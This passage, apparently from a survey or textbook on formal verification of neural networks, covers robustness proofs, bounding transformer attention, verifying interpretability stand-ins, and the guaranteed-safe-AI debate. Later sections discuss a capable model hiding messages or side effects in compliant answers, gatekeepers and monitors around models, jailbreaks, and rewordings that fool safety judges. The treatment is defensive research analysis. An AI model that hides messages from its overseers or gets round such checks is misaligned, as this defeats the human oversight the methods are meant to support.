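Verification also takes a lot of computing time. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each, about 35 days of computing in total. These timeouts make it hard to tell which network is better. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the normal one, but more than twice as many timeouts. If every timed-out image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the normal one 72.6%, so the wide network may be more robust but harder to verify.

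Kaulen selected 60 of these queries for the 2026 competition, deliberately including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, 27 with proofs and 11 with counterexamples.

Similar training can also make controllers faster to verify. In the closed-loop competition, two robot controllers had the same layout, but one was trained on sets of states and the other on single points. CORA verified the set-trained controller in 2.3 seconds and the point-trained one in 412 seconds.

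### From test images to new ones

A certified accuracy of 66% means that 66% of the test images were classified correctly and proved robust. These proofs do not cover a new image, which almost certainly lies outside every certified region. If new images come from the same source as the test images, we can expect about 66% of them to be certifiable, but this is a statistical estimate. It does not identify which images are robust, and it may be wrong if the camera, weather or location changes.

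A system could run the verifier on each new image as it arrives. This would be too slow for many uses, and it would prove only that nearby images get the same label, which could be wrong because nobody has checked it yet.

Global robustness would cover every input in advance. Its simplest version requires any two inputs within a small distance of each other to get the same label, but only a classifier that gives every input the same label can meet this requirement. A classifier that uses more than one label must switch between them somewhere, and inputs on either side of that boundary can be as close together as we like.

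Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, avoid this by using the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen label. They compare two definitions:

- **Asymmetric:** if the network is confident about an input, every nearby input must get the same label.
- **Symmetric:** if the network is confident about two nearby inputs, both must get the same label.

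Suppose a network recognises activities from a wearable sensor, and the confidence threshold is 90%. It labels one reading "walking" with 95% confidence and a nearby reading "sitting" with 55%. This pair breaks the asymmetric rule but not the symmetric one. The symmetric rule makes sense if a person reviews uncertain predictions or the system postpones a decision on them.

As with Reluplex, the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network, but analysing them separately ignores how close their inputs are. In the two-input network used throughout, y lies between −4 and 0, so separate ranges show only that the two outputs differ by at most 4. If each input differs by at most 0.01 between the copies, the sum s differs by at most 0.02. A ReLU never increases a difference, so a and b also differ by at most 0.02 each, and y by at most 0.04.

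TwoSafe, a tool by Athavale and colleagues, tracks both copies and the difference between them, layer by layer. It represents all three as zonotopes, which give tighter bounds than plain ranges. The researchers also checked the core of their soundness proof in the proof assistant Isabelle.

Earlier tools for confidence-based global robustness could handle networks with about 15 ReLU neurons. TwoSafe works on networks with 500 ReLUs, or with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. Its test cases include a network that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises human activities from wearable devices. These networks are still much smaller than the CIFAR-10 classifiers above.

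Global robustness also does not make a network accurate. A network that labels every reading "walking" with full confidence satisfies both definitions.

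## Transformers and language models

A transformer, the design behind current language models, multiplies its values by each other as well as by fixed weights, while most of the networks described so far multiply only by fixed weights. It splits the input into tokens (words or parts of words in a text, square patches in an image) and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The embeddings pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information between tokens, and a small feedforward network, the MLP, processes each token separately.

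### Why transformers are hard to bound

For each token j, an attention layer multiplies the token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query q_j, a key k_j and a value v_j. It then calculates a new vector for token i from all the tokens j that token i can draw on:

- score: a_ij = q_i · k_j / √d, where d is the length of a query
- weight: s_ij = e^(a_ij) / Σ_m e^(a_im)
- output: o_i = Σ_j s_ij v_j

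The second step, softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. An attention layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel.

Attention scores and outputs both contain products of two varying numbers. A MILP cannot represent such a product exactly, and linear bounds on it can be loose. If q and k each lie between −1 and 1, the best linear bounds at q = k = 0 are −1 and 1, although the product there is 0. If q and k lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the bounds at that point are only ±0.01. The error shrinks with the square of the range, so very small regions are much easier to verify.

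Queries and keys depend on the same inputs. If q and k both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their product x² is never negative, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 because it treats q and k as independent. Each attention score in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is a sum of 64 products, and errors in some of them can cancel errors in others. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that CROWN loses this cancellation because it bounds each product separately. CROWN proved 43.5% of the verification queries about GPT-2's first attention layer, while an interval method that bounds the whole sum proved 52.3%.

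Bounding each softmax weight separately ignores that the weights add up to 1. Suppose token A's weight lies between 0.38 and 0.70, B's between 0.20 and 0.40, and C's between 0.10 and 0.15. Separately, these ranges allow B to outweigh A. But B and C add up to at most 0.55, so A must be at least 0.45 and always has the largest weight. Zhang and colleagues build the constraint that the weights add up to 1 into their verifier. Softmax also never changes the order of the scores, so to check only which token gets the most weight, a verifier can compare the scores directly.

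Most language models also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation. If the verifier's bounds on the standard deviation include values close to zero, its bounds on the result can be extremely wide. On BERT-tiny, a language model with 4.4 million parameters, interval arithmetic gave ranges about 10^15 wide. The real values are never that large, because before the layer rescales them by fixed weights, no entry in a normalised vector of length d can exceed √(d − 1), which is about 28 for GPT-2.

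These errors build up with depth. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer whose vectors had only eight entries, and tried to prove which token gets the most attention. When they passed a set of inputs through the model one layer at a time, they succeeded on 12.5% of queries in the third layer and none in the fourth. Attacks had failed on 95% of the third-layer queries and 80% of the fourth-layer queries.

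### Sets of sentences and regions around embeddings

The number of possible texts of a given length is the vocabulary size raised to the power of that length. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10^37 possible eight-token texts. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, note that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every text in the set it is checking. To avoid this, the verifier needs a set with some structure it can use.

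One option is to verify the model on a finite list of sentences. If ten words in a sentence each have five acceptable versions, there are about 9.8 million combinations, and a computer could run a small model on all of them, which would be a complete proof for those sentences. With 20 such words there are about 95 trillion combinations, too many to try.

The other option is to verify a continuous region. For each word, the verifier takes the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all five versions, and lets the word's embedding lie anywhere in that box. One query then covers all 95 trillion sentences, and an "unsat" result proves the property for every one of them. The region also includes vectors that do not correspond to any word, so the counterexample from a "sat" result may not be a real sentence. Neither approach covers a rewording that is not on the list, unless its embeddings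 happen to fall inside the region.

Many studies instead allow every entry of every embedding to change by a small amount ε. This region can be too small to contain any other sentence. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their usual values of ε, 0.001 and 0.002, are 3% to 7% of the change needed to reach the nearest other token. A proof over such a region covers one real text. It shows that the result is stable under small numerical changes, but not that it would stay the same if a word were replaced with a synonym.

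### Small transformers and a sentence filter

VNN-COMP tests verifiers on complete transformers, but only very small ones. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition included two vision transformers, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The models have two or three layers and divide each image into 4 or 16 patches. Their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear once training stops. The models label about 60% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

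The benchmark tests whether changing each pixel by up to 1/255 can alter the label of any of 200 images. The set excludes images whose label an attack could change and images that a simple version of CROWN could verify. Each proof covers the whole network, from pixels to label, within a small region around one image.

In safeNLP, the competition's language benchmark, the proof covers only a small classifier that runs after the language model. The language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a vector. The classifier then takes 30 numbers representing the sentence and assigns one of two labels. It has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters. One version recognises users asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. Such a classifier could screen messages before they reach a chatbot.

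To build a query, Marco Casadio and colleagues changed characters and words in a sentence and had a language model rephrase it. They took the smallest box containing the Sentence-BERT embeddings of all the versions. The property requires a small classifier to give every point in this box the positive label. A proof guarantees that label for all the generated versions, but it does not show that the embedding of a new rewording will fall inside the box. The box may also contain embeddings of sentences with a different meaning, which a classifier that satisfies the property would also label positive.

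Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026), which works towards representing sets of values in large GPT models.

### Attention in GPT-2

GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and 12 blocks. Zhang and colleagues verified parts of its attention using polynomials, which represent the products of queries and keys exactly instead of enclosing them between linear bounds. The main property requires a given head, at a given position in the text, to keep giving the most attention to the same token. With texts of eight tokens and ε = 0.001, they obtained these results:

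| Attention layer | Texts | Queries | Passed the verifier | No counterexample found by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 480 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| Second | 5 | 480 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| Third | 1 | 96 | 27.1% | 62.5% |

Only the first row is based entirely on calculated bounds. For later layers, Zhang and colleagues replace everything before the target layer with a linear approximation around the original text. They estimate the approximation error from 30 sampled points and multiply that estimate by a safety factor. The largest error may lie at a point they did not sample, so the results for later layers are not strict proofs, although Zhang and colleagues call them sound.

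Zhang and colleagues also give a formula for a guaranteed limit on this error, but on their four-layer test model that limit was about 75 to 2,000 times larger than the sampled estimate. A verifier that used the guaranteed limit would probably prove far less.

They also checked whether GPT-2's most likely next token could change, which involves all 12 blocks. Of 50 texts, 92% passed at ε = 0.001 and 40% at ε = 0.002. This check also relies on sampled estimates. In an earlier version with a safety factor of 1.5, attacks changed the prediction in two cases that had passed. The researchers raised the factor to 2, and their attacks then found no more errors. This is useful evidence that the predictions are stable, but the choice of safety factor depended on which attacks they tried.

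Some of the first-layer results also look wrong. For a second property, which requires the token that gets the most attention to keep at least 20% of it, the verifier passed 95.4% of queries, but attacks had found violations in 11%. With ε = 0.005, it passed 85.4%, but attacks found violations in more than half. Some of these certificates must be false unless the two figures measure different things. The first-layer results in the table do not have this problem.

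First-layer certificates can help test claims about what a head does. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend to an earlier copy of the current word. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. With ε = 0.0005, they proved that one head's attention was stable in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the other head in only one. The second head may be less stable, or the bounds may be too loose to prove that it is stable. Even for the first head, the proof covers only its attention and does not limit what GPT-2 writes.

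### Comparing a layer with an interpretable stand-in

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network whose neurons, called features, are easier to label, and study those instead. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce the vector at some layer using only a few active features. A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input.

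If a safety auditor uses these features to spot dangerous requests, the stand-in has to match the model on unusual wordings too. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write this as a property. For every vector h in a set H, and every entry of the output:

- sparse autoencoder: |h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ
- transcoder: |MLP(h) − TC(h)| ≤ δ

A smaller δ means a closer match. The transcoder property includes the weights of one of the language model's MLPs. The autoencoder property compares the stand-in's output with its own input, so it includes none of the language model's weights, and the researchers use the language model only to build H.

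#### Building the input set and finding δ

Ladner and Althoff chose an ambiguous word in each of 200 test sentences and changed the words before it. The mildest change replaced one word with a synonym. They ran the real model on every version, recorded the chosen word's vector at each layer they wanted to test, and took the smallest box containing the vectors from that layer. They used a separate box for each layer because current verifiers cannot carry a useful set of vectors through the whole model.

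They then searched for the smallest δ they could prove through repeated feasibility checks, as in the binary search described earlier. The search usually starts at δ = 100. It halves δ if the verifier CORA proves the property and doubles δ if CORA finds a counterexample or runs out of time. Once one value has succeeded and another has failed, the search tries their geometric mean. For example, if 50 succeeds and 25 fails, the next value is √(25 × 50), or about 35. The geometric mean is useful because the values range from below 1 to over 50,000.

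The search stops after 12 queries, each limited to ten seconds. A timeout counts as a failure, so the result is an upper bound on the real worst gap, and attacks provide a lower bound. CORA encloses all possible differences between the two networks, which already implies a value of δ. An optimization query could therefore return a bound after one pass and then improve it.

The GPT-2 autoencoder has 24,576 features for vectors with 768 entries, but only its middle layer is nonlinear. After CORA replaces that layer with a linear approximation and an error range, it can merge the weight matrices on either side into one 768 × 768 matrix, which reduces the computation in the main step by a factor of 32. A typical sentence took about 1.4 minutes per layer on a laptop.

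For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the median provable δ was below 1. Both the median δ and the gaps found by attacks grew in later layers, so loose bounds alone don't explain the increase. Gaps were generally larger for transcoders, which have to imitate an MLP instead of just copying their input.

#### What training improved

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder with a loss that penalises the size of the set of possible errors. This reduced the provable δ by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, which makes the output easier to read.

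The remaining bound is still large, with a median of about 50 and values above 870 for a quarter of the sentences. Half of the boxes extend no more than 0.69 from their centre in any direction, so the proof allows the autoencoder's error to be far larger than the changes the rewordings cause.

Tests with boxes of fixed size show where the training helps. The table gives the median provable δ at the same layer:

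| Largest change per entry | Original autoencoder | Retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Retraining made the bound worse for the smallest boxes, probably because the new autoencoder reproduces ordinary vectors less accurately.

#### Which features survive

The same calculation gives each feature a lowest and a highest possible value over the box. A feature is certain to stay among the 20 most active if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. Only two or three of the original 20 pass this test at layer 6, even after retraining.

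Attacks confirm that features can change a lot. In one example, Gemma 2 2B processed a sentence about using laboratory equipment to "culture a sample", and four of the eight most active features for "culture" concerned biology. An attack found a vector in the box for which all four dropped out of the top eight, but Ladner and Althoff do not show that any real sentence produces this vector.

A change in features also doesn't prove that the stand-in is wrong, because the model's own behaviour may have changed. GPT-2 predicts a different next token after 21% of the single-synonym changes. Conversely, a stand-in that always showed the same 20 features would pass the survival test perfectly but give an auditor no information, so Ladner and Althoff also require a small δ. Even a small δ would not guarantee that the stand-in has a feature for every dangerous topic.

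#### From one layer to the whole model

Ladner and Althoff propose linking the layers by proving that each block maps every vector in its input box to a vector inside the next block's box. If this held for every block, starting from a box around the sentence's embeddings, the separate results would apply to the whole model. The boxes are currently too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

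Larger boxes would make the links easier to prove but the stand-ins harder to verify. In the table above, increasing the allowed change from 0.1 to 0.5 made the retrained autoencoder's bound about 190 times larger. One suggestion is to retrain parts of the language model itself so that its blocks produce smaller output sets.

They also bounded the worst-case error of autoencoders for models with more than a billion parameters. The autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B has 131,072 features, and its median worst-case error at layer 1 under single-synonym changes lies between 0.055 and 0.225. But these proofs include none of Llama's weights, so they do not show that a language model with a billion parameters has been verified.

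### Turning a transformer into an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler model that is easier to analyse. The automaton reads a text one token at a time and keeps a short list of numbers, which it multiplies by a fixed matrix for each token. After the last token, it combines the numbers into a single output. Existing algorithms can compare such automata and combine them with rules about which texts are allowed, so a proof could cover every text that follows a grammar without listing the texts or drawing a region around their embeddings.

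The first step of the conversion rewrites attention as a running average. Suppose two tokens have values 10 and 2 and unnormalised weights 1 and 3. After the first token, the total weight is 1 and the average is 10. After the second, the total is 4 and the average is (1 × 10 + 3 × 2)/4 = 4, which is what softmax attention gives. (The paper then divides by the total weight again, which must be a mistake.) The weights depend on the last token's query, so the calculation can't start until that token is known, and it has to start again whenever the text grows.

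The second step builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output on the two joined together. If every row is a combination of the same r rows, an automaton with r states can reproduce the table exactly. Otherwise the automaton only approximates the table, and a property proved for the automaton carries over to the transformer only if the margin is larger than the approximation error.

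This table grows exponentially with the length of the text. With GPT-2's vocabulary and beginnings of at most two tokens, it would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. The construction also covers only one attention layer, with no MLP or normalisation. Agarwal and colleagues have not run it on a real transformer, and they name this exponential growth as the main obstacle.

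## Safety properties that lack a formula

Better solvers would help with every obstacle described so far, but not with proving that a language model never deceives its users. A solver needs a set of allowed inputs and a test that separates acceptable from unacceptable outputs, and properties such as "does not deceive" and "causes no harm" specify neither.

Whether a false statement is a lie or an honest mistake depends on what the speaker believes, so a test for deception must examine the model's beliefs as well as its words. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that this would require a reliable way to extract those beliefs, which is difficult when the model's workings are opaque.

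Harm depends on what happens after the model replies. The same dose of a medicine can cure one reader and poison another, so a test of the text alone can't distinguish good advice from harmful advice. People also disagree about whether some outcomes are harmful.

The input set is also hard to specify completely. We could define it as every text up to some length, but a text may leave out who is asking and what they will do with the answer.

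### Putting a learned judge in the formula

One way to fill these gaps is to train another model to make the judgement. Take the property "refuses dangerous requests". Let M(x) be the language model's reply to a request x, and suppose it always gives the same reply to the same request. One judge, D, scores how dangerous a request is, and another, R, scores how much a reply looks like a refusal. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The property is then that every allowed x satisfies

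f(x) = max(0.5 − D(x), R(M(x)) − 0.5) > 0

This is an ordinary "or" condition: either D rates the request as safe, or R rates the reply as a refusal. A solver could in principle handle it, since both judges are networks. But the formula gives the wrong result whenever a judge is wrong:

| What really happens | D(x) | R(M(x)) | f(x) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers a dangerous request in unusual wording | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Passes |
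| The model apologises, then gives dangerous instructions | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Passes |
| The model answers a harmless chemistry question | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 | Fails |

A proof that f is always positive is therefore only a proof about the judges' scores. If D rated every request as safe, every language model would pass. To prove the original property, we would also have to prove that D rates every dangerous request as dangerous and that R never rates an answer as a refusal. Those statements still depend on "dangerous" and "refusal", the undefined words that the formula was supposed to replace.

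Developers can test the judges on examples that people have labelled, but the measured error rate applies only to similar examples. A minor rewording can also change a judge's verdict. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, it changes the features an auditor would read from "pathogen" to "workplace", so the auditor would block one version of the request and allow the other.

### What the worst learned score means

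Optimization does not avoid the problem. Suppose a learned score rates the harm in a model's replies from 0 to 10, and the model can give only three replies:

| Reply | Real harm | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 9 |

The solver correctly reports C as the worst case, with a score of 9. A person who reads C can see that it is harmless, but nothing in the result identifies B. Maximising the score tends to select inputs on which the judge greatly overestimates harm. Dalrymple and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

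The optimum would limit real harm if we knew that the judge never underestimates harm by more than some amount E:

worst real harm ≤ worst learned score + E

E is 4 here because of reply B, so the limit is 13, which is above the scale's maximum of 10. In practice E is unknown, and proving a value for it would require the missing definition of harm.

Learning the score from human preferences adds another uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit several reward functions. Functions that agree on all the data could still disagree about the worst case. Maximising a learned score is still useful for finding examples for people to inspect, but a bound on that score is not a safety margin.

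### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of powerful AI should have to provide quantitative evidence of safety, as aircraft makers do. They think testing can't supply enough of it. Testers spent several months on ChatGPT before its release, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day.

Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in that model. The proof may rule out violations or only bound their probability.

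Because world models will be imperfect, one proposal is to include their error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to require an AI to prove that its recommended actions are safe. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark goes further and proposes not deploying the most powerful networks at all. Developers would use these networks to discover algorithms and write them as ordinary code, then deploy only code that comes with a proof. He argues that if a scientist invented a better way to fly a rocket, we would ask for the program and check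 it rather than put the scientist at the controls.

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that such proofs will not give strong guarantees about the physical world. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, quotes his main objections and answers them:

| Dickson's objection | Ammann's reply |
|---|---|
| A proof covers a simplified model. The proof for the Perseverance Mars lander covered its software, not the landing or a faulty transistor. | The model can be cautious instead of exact, and a monitor can switch to a backup if reality departs from it. |
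| A physical model needs detailed data about its starting conditions. | A model that allows for a range of conditions does not need exact data. |
| Guarantees will cover only short periods. | Short guarantees are enough if a backup can take over at the end of each one. |
| AI will help with proofs, but modelling and specification are harder. | AI can draft models and find gaps in specifications, while people check the results. |
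| Nobody can tell whether the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. | Cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware can link the two. |

Ammann first replies by applying relaxation to a model of the world instead of a network. A relaxed world model can also be too loose to prove anything useful. Her example is a check on whether a virus could infect people, which Dickson thinks is too complex to model. Ammann suggests checking instead whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and rejecting the virus if so. She admits that this would also reject some useful gene therapies. The check would need a reliable model of how proteins interact, and it does not cover a DNA sequence that codes for a poison.

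Omohundro suggests a simpler rule in a comment on Ammann's reply, which is that a DNA synthesis machine should make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. This property has an exact formula, since a sequence is either on the list or not, but the board must make the difficult judgement about harm when it approves sequences.

Some of the dispute is about what the proposal promises. Dickson objects to claims of a 0% failure rate. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that Dalrymple and colleagues' specifications can allow a stated probability of harm. That is a fair account of their paper, but Tegmark and Omohundro do claim that their path "guarantees safe controlled AGI".

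In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that it matches reality. He also says that verifiers are far from able to handle the weights of large models. Ammann largely agrees about the weights, but says the approach checks a large model's outputs against the world model and doesn't require a proof about the large model itself. Hatfield-Dodds replies that the proposal is "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration.

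Both sides support verified software, and Ammann agrees that natural language is too open-ended for the approach to produce safe chatbots. They disagree about whether a model of a complex physical system can be conservative enough to be sound and still precise enough to be useful. This is possible for small simulated systems, such as the quadrotor described earlier. Nobody has shown that it is possible for a virus or an economy, so the burden of proof is still on the approach's supporters.

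### Verifying a small part around a large model

When a large model chooses actions, engineers can sometimes check each action before it takes effect instead of analysing the model. Ammann describes one such design, the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller acts only while a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety. Otherwise the backup takes over.

The one-variable system from the section on controllers shows how this works. Its next state is 1.5x + u, where the motor limits u to between −0.4 and 0.4, and the simple controller can recover from any state with |x| < 0.8. Suppose x = 0.6:

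| Advanced controller's proposal | Next state | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| u = −0.2 | 0.7 | Allow it, because the backup can still recover |
| u = 0.1 | 1.0 | Use the backup's u = −0.4, which gives 0.5 |

The state never leaves the recoverable range, however the advanced controller works. The proof covers only the backup and a one-line check, so the advanced controller could have a trillion parameters. The proof still depends on the equation for the next state, and it doesn't show that the system will do anything useful.

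A similar gatekeeper can limit a language model that acts through software. It can be a short program that blocks every payment above a fixed amount or every command outside an approved list. The program works for any text the model might produce, including its response to an attack. But a series of individually permitted actions can still cause harm, and the gatekeeper does not check whether the model's advice is honest.

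A capable model might also hide a message or a harmful side effect in an answer that meets the specification. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The model can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. Few everyday questions have a single correct answer, so this would suit only narrow technical tasks.

### Verifying code that a model writes

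Tegmark uses "vericoding" to mean having an AI write both a program and a proof that the program meets a human's specification. A small checker, which he says is about 300 lines of Python, then checks the proof, as with the certificates described earlier.

In the tests he reports, AI systems completed both the program and the proof for 27% of tasks in the language Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. On the easier task of proving that existing code meets its specification, success rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When the AI fails to find a valid proof, the checker rejects the result, so the user is left without a program rather than with a false guarantee.

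The specification can still be wrong. If it only requires a sorting program to return a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. That requirement is easy to add, but nobody knows how to write the full specification for a program that decides whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, which is why people use learned models for such tasks.

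Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection to Tegmark's plan. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit code at the tasks it does best, so developers who deploy only verified code would be at a disadvantage. He also argues that anyone could turn a powerful tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. So although verified code makes software much safer, developers still need to make learned models safe.

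### Proofs based on how a network works

Understanding a network's mechanism can shorten a proof about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The transformers give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. Each increase of one in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so for the inputs 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention.

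There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the network on all of them. Shorter proofs use knowledge of the mechanism to treat many inputs together:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Analyse the main parts separately | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

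The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. But it bounds average accuracy, which is a weaker guarantee than proving that no violations exist. A bound of 95.31% allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers, and the proof does not identify them.

The shorter proofs lose accuracy because some parts of the network look like noise, and a proof has to assume that unexplained errors combine in the worst way. For example, 100 errors of 0.01 can add up to 1, although their total would typically be about 0.1 if their signs were random. In a deeper network, the worst-case total can quickly become too large for the proof to show anything.

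In 2024, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* extended the method to networks that learn operations from algebra, and proved bounds close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of those networks.

Each of these proofs required people to work out the mechanism and write a proof strategy by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this using a crosscoder, a network that describes the activity in many layers with one set of features. The proof treats each neuron as if a single feature controlled it and counts the other features' effects as error. In ordinary crosscoders, the largest feature accounts for only 30% of a neuron's total input from features. Training raised this share to 80% but increased the reconstruction error by 20%. Even so, the resulting bounds are useful only for some individual layers,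 not for a whole model.

Verifiers can also check a proposed mechanism directly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses them to find a circuit, a small part of a vision model, that provably agrees with the whole model throughout a continuous region of inputs. This guarantees that the circuit is an accurate explanation of the model in that region, but the behaviour it explains could still be unsafe.

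### Bounding the probability of a violation

A probabilistic property replaces the set of allowed inputs with a distribution, which gives the probability of each input or range of inputs. The question is whether

P(f(x) ≤ 0) < p

when x comes from that distribution. The methods below differ in how certain the answer is.

#### Sampling and conformal prediction

If n independent tests find no violation, we can be 95% confident that the violation probability is below about 3/n. For a million tests with no violations, that limit is about three in a million. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) notes that estimating the frequency of a behaviour with probability p can take on the order of 1/p samples, so sampling is impractical for very rare failures.

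Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold. Suppose a judge scores 999 replies that people labelled harmful, and we set an alarm to go off for any score at or above the tenth-lowest of these. The next harmful reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the alarm misses it with probability at most 10/1,000, or 1%. This holds even if the judge is poor, though a poor judge may set off the alarm for many harmless replies. The guarantee assumes that the new reply comes from the same source as the 999 and that the human labels are right.

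#### Exact bounds by branch and bound

Branch and bound can compute guaranteed bounds on the probability of a violation. The program splits the inputs into boxes and tries to prove that each box contains only safe inputs or only violations. The total probability of the violating boxes is the lower bound, and one minus the total probability of the safe boxes is the upper bound. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the undecided boxes.

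In the two-input network used throughout, y = −|x1 + x2| and both inputs lie between −2 and 2. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and the property is y > −3.2. The true violation probability is 4%. Interval arithmetic on smaller and smaller boxes gives:

| Side of each box | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 9.4% |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 7.8% |

An ordinary verifier can stop at the first violation, but this method has to keep going to measure how much of the input space is unsafe. Measuring this is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a 3SAT formula.

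*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) combined this approach with fast bound propagation. Its program averaged 21 seconds on a set of ACAS Xu robustness problems, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier program.

They also verified a fairness property, which requires a network to approve disadvantaged applicants at no less than 80% of the rate for advantaged applicants. If the proved ranges are 26–28% for disadvantaged applicants and 29–31% for advantaged applicants, the ratio is at least 26/31, or about 84%, and the property holds. The result depends on whether the chosen distribution matches the real applicants.

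#### Estimating rare outputs

For language models, researchers have estimates instead of proved bounds. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often transformers with one, two or four layers would produce a particular next token. The true probabilities, calculated from 4.3 billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually miss the token.

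The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the rare token more likely, then weights each input to correct for the change. An input that is 1,000 times more likely under the new distribution counts for 1/1,000 as much. The method fails if it never finds an input that produces the token.

Another method splits the model's final internal vector into two parts and treats them as independent. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It can assign a probability to an output that nobody has seen, but the estimate may be wrong if the parts are not independent.

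In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate, without sampling, how the distribution of neuron values changes from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method was in some cases over 100 times more efficient than sampling, and its advantage grew for rarer events. The networks had random weights, and the theory bounds the average error over such weights, so it gives no guarantee for a particular trained model.

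Agarwal and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether a language model's outputs closely match those of a simpler automaton. Even a close match allows rare failures. If the two sets of output probabilities differ by a total of 0.01, a harmful output that the automaton never produces could still appear in one of every 200 model replies.

### Why an attacker defeats a probability bound

A proof that no violation exists covers every input in the allowed set, regardless of who chooses it. Showing only that violations have probability below p is weaker, because the bound holds only while inputs come from the stated distribution, and an attacker can choose inputs that do not.

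In the two-input network, the gradient attack described earlier raises the probability of violating y > −3.9 from 0.06% for random inputs to 100%. Wu and Hilton give jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a language model's safeguards, as an example of the same problem. Once someone finds a prompt that works, they can share it for everyone to use.

If the input distribution changes so that no input becomes more than k times as likely, the probability of a violation grows by at most a factor of k. For k = 1,000, a bound of one in a billion becomes one in a million. This could cover a gradual change in ordinary use, but an attacker who repeats one prompt can make that prompt billions of times more likely.

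Even without attackers, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of a violation on each request would average one violation a day if it handled a billion requests a day. That rate might be acceptable for wrong film recommendations but not for instructions that help someone make a weapon.

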